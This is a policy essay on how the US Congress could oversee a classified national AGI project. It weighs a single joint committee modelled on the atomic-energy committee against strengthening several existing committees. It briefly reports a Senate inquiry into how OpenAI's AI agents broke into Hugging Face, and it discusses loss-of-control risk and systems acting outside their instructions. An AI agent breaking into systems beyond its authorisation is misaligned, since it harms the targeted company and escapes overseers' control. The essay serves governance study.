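# Designing legislative oversight for a classified national AGI project

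## What a classified national AGI project would be, and what Congress could already see of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence (AI) system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. In a national AGI project, a government owns, directs or controls a programme to build such a system, whether in its own laboratories or through companies. The project is classified when its results, methods or existence are official secrets. In legislative oversight, a legislature learns what the executive is doing, judges it, and changes or stops what it objects to. In the United States, this work falls mainly to House and Senate committees, each of which may hold hearings, write bills and demand documents on the subjects within its jurisdiction.

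Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes an IBM definition that covers a system able to match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task", which is stricter than requiring it to do nearly all cognitive work. If a statute required officials to tell Congress once AGI exists, the duty would begin later under the stricter definition, and officials who disliked the duty could argue that it had not begun at all.

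The arguments for and against such a project explain why oversight is worth designing in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. According to the paper, the project could impose safeguards centrally and would limit the spread of dangerous systems. The paper rates the risk of misuse as low, but it sees a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war, and of a bad political order that becomes permanent. These ratings are judgements by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt instead. The paper also lists an authoritarian power grab among the possible failures, and a legislature that cannot see the project would struggle to notice one.

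### Secrets, clearances and staff

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets out three levels of classification in the American system, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material at a given level, but they must also have a need to know it. Officials put the most sensitive material into compartments with their own access lists. A special access program is a classified program with stricter access rules than those for ordinary secrets of the same level. The government acknowledges that some of these programs exist and hides only their details, but it keeps the existence of others secret.

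Under the same order, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further for nuclear weapons data, making them secret from the moment they are created, whoever creates them. No equivalent law covers AI, so a model that a company trains with its own money generally stays outside the classification system until the government acquires some control over it, although the company may guard it just as closely as a trade secret.

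Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office and don't need a security clearance. The usual justification is the separation of powers, because an agency that could vet legislators could choose its own overseers. House members must swear an oath of secrecy before they receive classified material. Holding office doesn't entitle a member to see everything, however. Officials still apply the need-to-know test, and both chambers send most classified reports to particular committees.

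Congressional staff do need clearances. Executive agencies investigate the staff and decide whether to admit them to a compartment or special access program. Below, "cleared staff" means legislative employees who hold a clearance and whom the executive has admitted to the particular program. A member without cleared staff has to read the documents, question the scientists and remember the answers alone.

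### Money and the duty to report

Congress normally votes on a programme's money twice. An authorization act creates or continues the programme, sets conditions on it and usually sets a ceiling for its budget. An appropriation act gives the legal permission to spend, which the Constitution requires before any money leaves the Treasury. The Armed Services committees write the authorizations for Pentagon programmes, and the House and Senate intelligence committees write them for the intelligence agencies. The Appropriations committees write the appropriations for both. The figures for secret programmes are in classified annexes, which members can read in secure rooms. A department can also start a project with money from a broad research account, in which case Congress has funded the project without knowingly voting for it.

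Several statutes add notification duties, which require the executive to tell specified legislators of an event within a set time. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the President to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. Agency heads have the same duty, but with "due regard" for the protection of sensitive sources and methods, which leaves them some room to withhold information.

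Covert action is subject to stricter rules. The Act defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its role, with exceptions that include intelligence gathering and traditional military activities. The President must approve each covert action in a written finding and must normally report it to the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may report only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Building an AGI at home would not meet the definition, so these rules would not apply to it. Using one to sabotage a foreign laboratory might count as covert action, unless the armed forces did it and lawyers classified it as a traditional military activity.

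Section 119 of title 10 of the United States Code governs the Pentagon's special access programs. Each March the Secretary of Defense reports to the defense committees on every such program, describing it and giving its milestones and costs, and he must notify them at least thirty days before starting a new one. He can waive the requirement to include particular information if he believes that including it would harm national security, but he must then give that information to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Officials call such a program "waived", and the rest of Congress, including the committees' other members, may know nothing about it. Similar laws cover the intelligence agencies' "controlled access programs" and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

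These duties depend on money, categories of activity and the creation of programmes, not on what an AI system can do. If a model inside a Pentagon special access program became able in April to carry out most AI research without human help, Section 119 alone would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress until the following March. If the Secretary had waived reporting of the relevant details, only a handful of people would be told even then.

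### What each form of project would show

A project run by a government laboratory would give Congress the most records to examine. The Energy Department's national laboratories are the obvious hosts because they have supercomputers and long experience keeping nuclear secrets. Their researchers' work would be government information, so the executive could classify it, but committees could also demand documents containing it. Appropriators would see funding requests for buildings, chips and electricity, even if only in a classified annex.

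If the government contracted a consortium of companies, it would set the goals and perhaps supply secure sites, while the companies kept their own staff, computers and models. Congress could ask the contracting department for the contracts. It would have less power to obtain what the companies learned from privately funded work alongside the project, which could be most of what mattered. Even ordinary contracts are hard to examine. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This became public only because his outlet, The Intercept, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Secure sites that a consortium could use are also being developed. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, described a plan by the cloud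 company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for compartmented intelligence. The plan is for a hosting service, not an AGI project.

To compel production, the government would rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It is unsettled how far the Act could force a company to train a new kind of model rather than sell one it already has. A priority order goes to the supplier, and the committees with jurisdiction over the Act, Senate Banking and House Financial Services, do not ordinarily supervise secret weapons or intelligence programmes. This complicates how information would reach Congress, because the committees that know the law would not be the ones that know the programme.

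Outright nationalization would be the hardest form to begin in secret. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for property the government takes. A President who wanted to own the leading AI companies would therefore very probably need both a statute and a large appropriation, and Congress could write oversight terms into either. But once the companies had become a government laboratory, the government could classify the kind of work that outsiders could previously see in published research and commercial products.

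Partial ownership is a middle option between a contract and a takeover, and it need not involve Congress. In August 2025 the administration took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel without a new vote, using grant money that Congress had already provided. A shareholding might give a department some inside information about a company, but legislators would get that information only if the department passed it on.

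### Where things stood at the end of 2026

No classified AGI project is publicly known as of 1 December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a programme whose existence was secret would leave the same public record. That record consists of a recommendation, a study committee, a science programme, a task force and much discussion of ownership.

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI ahead of China. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission wanted Congress to provide long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI projects a "DX" rating, the top priority in the defence procurement system. In the terms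 used above, the proposal was for a consortium with an element of compelled priority. Despite the headline, this was the commission's proposal, and Congress has not enacted it.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's account of the compromise text, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must draft policy for AI systems more advanced than any now in existence, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also examine whether commanders could override such systems and what adversaries are doing to build AGI. Its findings are due to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027. This is the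 clearest existing duty to tell Congress anything about AGI, but it is a duty to report on policy, so a secret project elsewhere in the government could proceed without appearing in the committee's report.

The Genesis Mission looks more like a project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) web page, since revised, describes it as joining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities into a single system. Mother Jones reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Palantir and Amazon had pledged more than $2.4 billion to it by October 2026. Its stated aims are energy, scientific discovery and national security, not building AGI. Its structure is still instructive because it brings together government laboratories and private developers, with money promised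 by the companies. Appropriators have much less control over that money than over a line in the budget.

On 4 October 2026 the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its name reflects an executive order of 29 September that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents that are not statutes (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The Justice Department followed with its own task force on 5 November,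 which Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) described as meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud. The relabelling complicates the drafting of an oversight law, and is a reason to define a project by what its system can do rather than by its name.

The Force has 120 days to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force was at work by 16 October, so its report should arrive in the first half of February 2027, within about two weeks of the steering committee's deadline. The Pentagon must by law report its findings to Congress, whereas the Force answers to the President and his chief of staff, so legislators will see only what the White House shares or what they manage to extract. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*,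 the Force will consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would inform the executive, and Congress would need a second duty to ensure that it was told as well. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

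Government ownership of AI companies has gone from a fringe idea to one the president has raised. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a five per cent government stake in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued for full nationalization. None of these remarks or proposals has put a leading AI developer under government control.

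The executive branch is gaining insight into private AI work faster than the public is. The National Security Agency has a central part in a voluntary programme for testing companies' models, but its deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, federal agencies were sued over how little they had disclosed about such testing (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The Pentagon's main AI office took on the "Super Intelligence" name in the autumn, and outside experts have asked it to publish the kind of information it used to supply (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Congressional committees may receive in private what the public does not, but legislators outside those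 committees learn about AI much as everyone else does, so they have less to go on.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The President's opponents will then chair the committees and control their subpoenas, and many have promised to investigate AI. They have not settled how to organise the work. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and Senate Democrats have just re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response, but a caucus is an informal group and cannot compel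 testimony.

### Four positions

One camp would give full jurisdiction over the project to a single joint committee, modeled on the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A second would leave jurisdiction with the several committees that already have a claim to it and strengthen their staff, access and coordination. A third would have the President run the project and brief only a few congressional leaders, because its members fear leaks and delay more than an unsupervised executive. A fourth would rely on a statute requiring officials to notify Congress whenever specified events occur, above all when a system reaches a stated level of ability.

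Some of these approaches can be combined, and automatic notice in particular needs somebody to receive it. Their supporters disagree about whether the executive would tell Congress the truth, and whether a small group of overseers with privileged access would stay independent of the people it oversees. They also disagree about how much expert help legislators need to understand what they hear, and whether Congress should be able to block a single decision or only to cut off money and change the law afterwards. Another disagreement is over whether secrecy rules should stop a member who learns something alarming from telling the public. All four approaches face the problem that an AI system might gain a dangerous ability in less time than Congress takes to schedule a hearing.

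## The case for one joint committee with full jurisdiction

A joint committee has members from both the House and the Senate. The few that Congress has today study subjects such as taxation or manage shared services, and none of them can send a bill to the floor. Supporters of a single overseer want a much stronger joint committee for a national AGI project, one that would handle every bill, hearing and classified document about it. The existing committees would give up their jurisdiction over the project.

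Supporters of a single joint committee argue first that its members would develop more expertise. A member of an Armed Services committee has to follow shipbuilding, military pay, bases and dozens of weapons, and may have only a few hours a year for an AI programme. A member whose committee had no other subject could question the same officials year after year and would remember what they had promised last time. A joint committee would also be smaller. The Armed Services, Intelligence and Appropriations committees of the two chambers have well over a hundred members between them, so officials who want to withhold something can plausibly object that too many people would hear it. That objection would be weaker if they were briefing a joint committee of eighteen.

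Supporters also worry that the executive can choose its overseers. Different committees oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, so an administration could move sensitive work to the agency with the friendliest committee chairs, or assure each committee that another had been fully briefed. A single committee would keep jurisdiction over the project whichever agency ran it. It would also write the project's authorizing law, so if officials evaded its questions, it might impose new conditions on the project the following year.

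### How the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worked

Congress has tried this once, with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes an informal precursor from the Second World War. The executive hid the Manhattan Project's money in the budgets of several agencies, and only the chairmen of the two Appropriations and two Military Affairs committees reviewed the requests. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a book on the joint committee in 1961, suggested that this arrangement's success in keeping the secret may have influenced the people who drafted the postwar law.

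That law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, put the bomb and everything connected with it under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The commission's broad authority alarmed some legislators (Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke of "vast dictatorial domestic powers"), which probably helps explain why they accepted such a strong committee to oversee it. Neither chamber debated the committee much on the floor, and the Act left basic matters unsettled, including which house would supply the chair.

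Each house had nine seats on the committee, of which no party could hold more than five. The Speaker and the President pro tempore of the Senate picked the members, usually senior ones, and by custom included some from the Armed Services and foreign affairs committees. A seat carried no term limit and did not count against the Senate's caps on committee assignments, and few members gave up their seats. From 1953 the two houses took turns chairing the committee.

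The committee had almost total jurisdiction. Section 15(b) of the Act sent it all bills and other matters relating primarily to the commission or to "the development, use, or control of atomic energy". That excluded every other committee except Appropriations, which kept control of funding. From 1951, up to three of the joint committee's senators sat with Senate Appropriations when it considered atomic energy funding. House Appropriations never agreed to the same arrangement, and Green and Rosenthal called its relations with the joint committee "stormy".

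It could, however, report bills, which means sending them to the full chamber with a recommendation to pass them. The Congressional Research Service calls it the only permanent joint committee of modern times with that power. The eighteen members voted as one body and sent identical reports to both houses, and the second house usually passed whatever the first had passed. The power mattered less in the early years, because the commission had a permanent authorization and did not need a yearly bill. Congress began to require authorization for new construction in 1954, broadened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to all the commission's activities in 1963, after which the commission needed a bill every year that only this committee could write.

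The committee employed about twenty people at a time when the law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. It set their pay, and senior members of both parties from both houses approved the professional appointments. The Act also let it borrow the commission's personnel and facilities, which saved money and made the committee less separate from the agency it oversaw.

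The commission's duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities mattered most. Because the duty was statutory, it bound the executive, which an internal resolution of Congress could not do. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to give the committee any atomic information it requested. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had, or where it kept them, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. Supporters can cite his experience as proof that a joint committee can get accurate information. It equally shows how little the rest of Congress knew, because the committee guarded its monopoly on that information and had gained the power to classify its own documents.

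The committee also learned of some decisions before they took effect. From 1951, the commission had to submit any plan to exchange restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and then wait thirty days. Congress later required waiting periods for other decisions, including certain long-term electricity contracts. These waiting periods came with a legislative veto, a way to cancel an executive act without the President's signature. The Supreme Court has since held such vetoes unconstitutional.

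### Two episodes, and what gave the committee its power

Lewis Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953 while also advising President Eisenhower on atomic matters. He refused to give the committee certain information, arguing that his advice to the President was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. His successor, John McCone, won the committee's approval only after assuring it, in public and closed hearings, that he shared its view of how the commission should operate. In office, McCone repeatedly sided with the committee, even against the budget policy of the President who had appointed him.

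The executive's policy did change, but the duty to inform had not been enough to make Strauss talk. The committee prevailed through the Senate's power over appointments, and it had to wait for his term to end. Overseers of a project that might transform itself in months would not have that much time.

The other episode is the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. H. L. Nieburg, a political scientist quoted by the Congressional Research Service, reported in 1962 that the committee had received credit for that decision and for rescuing the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from hostile admirals. The committee's influence on the bomb decision is hard to separate from the military's, because the Pentagon was also pressing for the bomb when President Truman made the decision in 1950. In both cases, legislators were pushing cautious officials to build more. This is good evidence that such a committee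 can influence the executive, but much weaker evidence that it would restrain a project that officials were eager to speed up. The committee's closeness to the nuclear programme eventually became the main criticism of it and contributed to its abolition.

The committee had nearly all its formal powers from the start, but Green and Rosenthal described it as fairly passive until late 1949. It later became strong more by insisting on information before decisions were made, and then taking part in them, than by passing laws. Its strength also depended on its members agreeing. In 1973 the commission's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the commission's staff without the committee's consent, which earlier chairmen would hardly have dared to do. She succeeded because the committee's members disagreed about whether to stop her. Congress could therefore re-enact the 1946 text and still get a much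 weaker committee.

### Attempts to bring the model back

Proposals to revive the model have often followed intelligence failures and scandals. In 1987 the Tower Commission, which President Reagan had appointed to examine his aides' secret arms sales to Iran, recommended that Congress consider replacing its two intelligence committees with a joint one modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A House resolution from the same Congress (Bureauify, *A joint resolution to establish a Joint Committee on Intelligence*) would have given the new committee "appropriate legislative authority". The House sent it to a subcommittee of the Rules Committee, and it never became law.

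The idea came closest to adoption in 2004. In July the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and said that tinkering would not repair it. It proposed that Congress either create a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or give a single intelligence committee in each house power over both authorizations and appropriations. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have forbidden Congress to adjourn for the year until each house had changed its rules to adopt one of the two options, and Representatives Christopher Shays and Carolyn Maloney introduced a companion bill in the House. Congress adopted neither option. In October the Senate rearranged some committee jurisdictions and both chambers passed intelligence reform bills, but none of these measures created a joint committee.

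The membership of the working group that Senate leaders had assigned to the question suggests why. Its 22 senators included the chairmen and senior Democrats of Appropriations, Armed Services and Intelligence, who stood to lose most from either remedy. That is an inference from their interests, and there were also respectable reasons for doubt. Congress had given both intelligence committees the right to be "fully and currently informed" when it created them in the 1970s, so merging them would have added no new right to information from the executive. This history also weakens much of the case for copying the atomic statute, because the committees had worked under the same wording for a quarter of a century and the 9/11 Commission still judged them ineffective. The Congressional Research Service added that most legislators had deferred to the atomic committee because they had little interest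 in reactors and warheads, whereas virtually all of them cared about terrorism.

AI in 2026 resembles terrorism in that respect more than it resembles reactors. Still, late that year the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, proposed a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The committee would deal with automated AI research and development, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. The think tank considers that threat serious and urgent enough to require decisive action by Congress.

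A select committee is one that Congress creates for a particular subject, and the term "joint select committee" does not specify its powers. In 2011 Congress allowed a joint select committee on the deficit to send both chambers a bill for a guaranteed vote without amendments, though its members failed to agree on one. Other select committees can only investigate and recommend. An AI committee with only those powers could publicise a danger but would have to persuade other committees to legislate.

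Several Democrats have asked for committees that would work alongside existing ones. Senator Ben Ray Luján requested a Senate select committee in September, two weeks after Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar request. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wanted it to "complement, not displace" the others, and that his letter specified neither its membership nor its detailed jurisdiction. House Democrats were weighing their own select committee that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Chris Van Hollen's joint committee went further, but his plan also promised to strengthen the existing committees, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

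Even these milder versions met resistance. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics first. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, and Chuck Schumer has not taken a position, as Lau and colleagues reported. An exclusive joint committee would require existing committees to give up more jurisdiction than anything Luján or Van Hollen proposed. But each chair would give up much less if the joint committee covered a single secret project instead of AI in general.

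### A specification for an AGI project

Congress can create a joint committee with jurisdiction and subpoena power by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. But it needs a statute to place a binding duty on the executive. President Trump, who WFTV noted has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, would have to sign that statute, or Congress would have to override his veto. The incoming Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed for an override, so supporters would probably have to attach the committee to a bill the President needs, such as the yearly defense authorization, and win Republican votes for it.

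Nine members from each house is still a sensible number, but a new statute should turn the old custom into a rule by reserving seats for members of Armed Services, Intelligence and Appropriations. Including appropriators would address the atomic committee's greatest weakness. The old party ratio, which gave the majority party five of each house's nine seats, needs more thought. Different parties never controlled the two chambers during the atomic committee's life. If they did now, the committee would have nine Democrats and nine Republicans and could not issue a subpoena on a party-line vote. A rule letting any six members demand a document would allow the committee to keep getting information during a deadlock, and would also protect the minority in ordinary times.

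**Jurisdiction.** The 1946 wording would be too broad for AI. A committee in charge of the development, use or control of AI would have a claim on hospital software, copyright and schools, and other committee chairs would fight it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), a guide by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Senate Banking already oversees export controls and government contracts, and House Energy and Commerce covers the Departments of Energy and Commerce. A workable statute would leave commercial regulation and export controls with their current committees. It would give the joint committee jurisdiction over any programme in which the government owns, directs or controls the training or operation of an AI system above a stated level of ability, whatever the programme is called and whichever agency houses it. This would include contractors' work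 for the project. Officials might still argue that a system was not capable enough to count, or that a company was directing the work instead of the government, so the committee would need a right to see the evidence for such a claim.

**Powers.** The committee should have the power from its first day to authorize everything the project does each year, which its predecessor did not get until 1963. Spending without that authorization should be banned. The ban would have to cover private contributions, because company money like that pledged to the Genesis Mission could otherwise sustain a project that Congress had declined to fund. Strauss's long refusal suggests making the project's director subject to Senate confirmation for a short fixed term. Thirty-day waiting periods could apply to a few serious steps, such as connecting the system to weapons or giving an ally its weights, the numbers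 that make up a trained model. The waiting period for sharing weights would closely parallel the 1951 rule on atomic data. The committee could use the thirty days to object and draft legislation, but it could not cancel the step by its own vote.

**Documents owed.** A general duty to keep the committee informed should remain, because no list can anticipate everything. But a list makes a refusal visible. It might include:

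- the order creating the project, and the names of the people with authority to direct the system or change its instructions;
- budgets and contracts, including what companies contribute in money, staff and computing;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, with the test methods and the raw records;
- reports of security breaches, and of any occasion when a system acted outside its instructions;
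- legal opinions on which the project relies to withhold information or to use the system abroad.

The statute should place the same duties directly on contractors, since in a consortium the companies might hold most of the test records. It should also state that the President's claim to confidential advice does not cover test results and incident reports. A court might not enforce every such clause, but officials would have to make that claim to the committee openly instead of leaving a document out.

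The committee could reasonably start with twenty staff, hired jointly by both parties as before, but more of them would have to be engineers who can tell a sound test from one that only makes the system look good. The statute should give them access to the project, because if the agency had to approve each admission, it would be choosing who inspected it. For the same reason, the committee should end the old practice of borrowing the commission's personnel.

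### The loss of a second look

Critics object that a joint committee removes much of the protection of having two chambers, in which one can catch what the other missed, on a subject where most members have no other source of information. The Congressional Research Service likened the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to a one-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress, and the committee's record supports the comparison. When the House and Senate pass different bills, a conference committee of members from both usually works out a common text. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual atomic energy authorizations needed a conference, and the joint committee supplied the conferees. Green and Rosenthal observed that Congress had fewer alternatives to choose from as a result, and that the committee and the executive settled many important questions by negotiation, without public debate.

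The voting rule made matters worse. A motion passed with ten of the eighteen votes, so nine senators and one representative could in principle have sent the House a bill that the other eight representatives on the committee opposed.

Supporters can fairly reply that two committees provide two independent reviews only if both have access. Under the present rules for waived programs, each chamber may have only a handful of leaders who hear a summary. One committee that reads the test records could be a better check than two sets of leaders who do not. This argument holds against the current system but is weaker against two well-staffed committees with full access, which would reduce secrecy somewhat but keep the chambers independent.

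Changes to the design could recover part of what the merger loses. The statute could require a majority of the committee's members from each house to approve a bill before the committee reported it, which would add almost no delay or risk to secrecy. A stronger version would have all eighteen members hold hearings together and share a staff, while the nine senators and nine representatives each wrote their own bill. The Congressional Research Service raised a related idea in 2004, in which the two intelligence committees would remain separate but sit as a joint panel for certain tasks, as they had in their 2002 inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Leaving the Appropriations committees outside the merger would preserve another check, as long as their members could see the same records.

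Separate votes would still leave all eighteen members relying on the same briefings and the same staff. If project officials misled them, no second group of investigators would be asking the same questions and comparing the answers. Giving the minority, or either house's nine members, the right to commission their own technical review would help, but it would also admit more people to the secret and restore some of the executive's excuse for withholding it.

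## The case for strengthening several existing committees

Keeping oversight with several committees would provide a second group of investigators, which a merged committee lacks. The committees that already oversee the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department would each keep their share of the work. Congress would give them more technical staff, fuller access to the project and a way to compare what officials had told each of them.

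Officials would find it harder to mislead several committees than one because each committee sees a different part of the project. Suppose they told the Armed Services committees that a system still depended on human researchers to improve it, while asking appropriators to fund many more chips and fewer researchers. Either statement might seem plausible on its own, but a staff member who had seen both would know to ask why the project needed fewer researchers.

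As a hypothetical example, if each committee has a 40% chance of catching a false statement, one committee would miss it 60% of the time, while three working independently would all miss it only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But if all three rely on the same briefing from the same official, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that they all miss the statement will stay near 60%.

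Similar reasoning applies to capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the body it oversees. Until the mid-1970s, small subcommittees of the Armed Services committees supervised the CIA. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service study, calls their oversight nominal and notes that many people thought them too close to the agency to be objective. In 1975, after press reports of domestic spying, each chamber set up an investigation, one under Senator Frank Church and the other under Representative Otis Pike. The episode is good evidence for having overseers who do not regularly work with an agency. It gives less support to relying on existing committees, because Congress had to create new ones to find out what the old ones had missed.

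If companies built the AGI, the committees' independence would be harder to protect, because the same firms could lobby members of every committee. When House Democrats formed an AI panel in December 2025, critics objected to some members' ties to the industry. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* mentions Representative Josh Gottheimer, a former Microsoft executive who owned millions of dollars of the company's stock and had said an independent manager controlled his portfolio.

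Shared jurisdiction also lets one committee start an inquiry when another committee's chair does not want one. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who led a subcommittee on disaster management, told OpenAI that he was investigating how its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Hindustan Times reported. If one committee had held exclusive jurisdiction over AI, its chair could have declined to investigate, and Hawley would have had a weaker claim to do so.

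Existing committees could also start at once. They have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, and the intelligence and defense committees have statutory rights to certain information. Temporary bodies are easier to end than these committees. The House had a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, but MS NOW reported that Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene it, so Democrats formed their own panel.

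### The committees with a claim

The committees involved would depend on who hosted the project and how the government paid for it. The table below covers a hypothetical project in which a consortium of companies works at an Energy Department site, with Pentagon money, help from the National Security Agency and chips obtained under the Defense Production Act.

| Ground for the claim | Senate committee | House committee |
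|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies that guard or use the system | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Pentagon programmes and nuclear weapons laboratories | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Civilian research at the national laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Commercial AI and the Commerce Department | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
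| Cyberattacks and critical infrastructure | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Compelled production | Banking | Financial Services |
| Money | Appropriations (Defense, Energy and Water, and Commerce-Justice-Science subcommittees) | Appropriations (the same three subcommittees) |

That makes seven committees in each chamber, or fourteen in all. The Judiciary and foreign affairs committees could also claim jurisdiction if the project used surveillance data or the government shared the system with allies.

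The two chambers also divide subjects differently. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced companion bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill went to Oversight and Government Reform, which isn't in the table, and the Senate bill went to Commerce. A project's supporters could use such differences to steer legislation towards committees with friendly chairs.

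Several of these committees already have relevant knowledge. House Homeland Security opened a joint inquiry into Chinese AI models with the House's select committee on China in April 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, its members watched Anthropic demonstrate Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software, a month later. The House Science Committee oversees nearly all federal research, and its expected chair, Zoe Lofgren, named AI among her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The committee would be a natural overseer of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI science programme. Adam Smith, who led House Armed Services from 2019 to 2023, is expected to lead it again, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A new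 committee would need months to gain this experience.

### How the committees overlap

The Senate Intelligence Committee has some links to the others by design. The resolution that created it in 1976 reserves two seats each for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, divided between the parties. In 2004 the Senate added the chair and senior minority member of Armed Services as nonvoting members. A 2007 agreement let staff of the Intelligence and Appropriations committees attend one another's proceedings. The House Intelligence Committee must also include members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Judiciary.

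These links cover defence and money well, but no seat is reserved for Energy, Commerce or Banking. A senator who sits on two committees can't tell one everything they learn on the other, because its members may not have access to the same compartment. Overlapping membership helps a few senators notice contradictions, but it doesn't allow whole committees to compare records.

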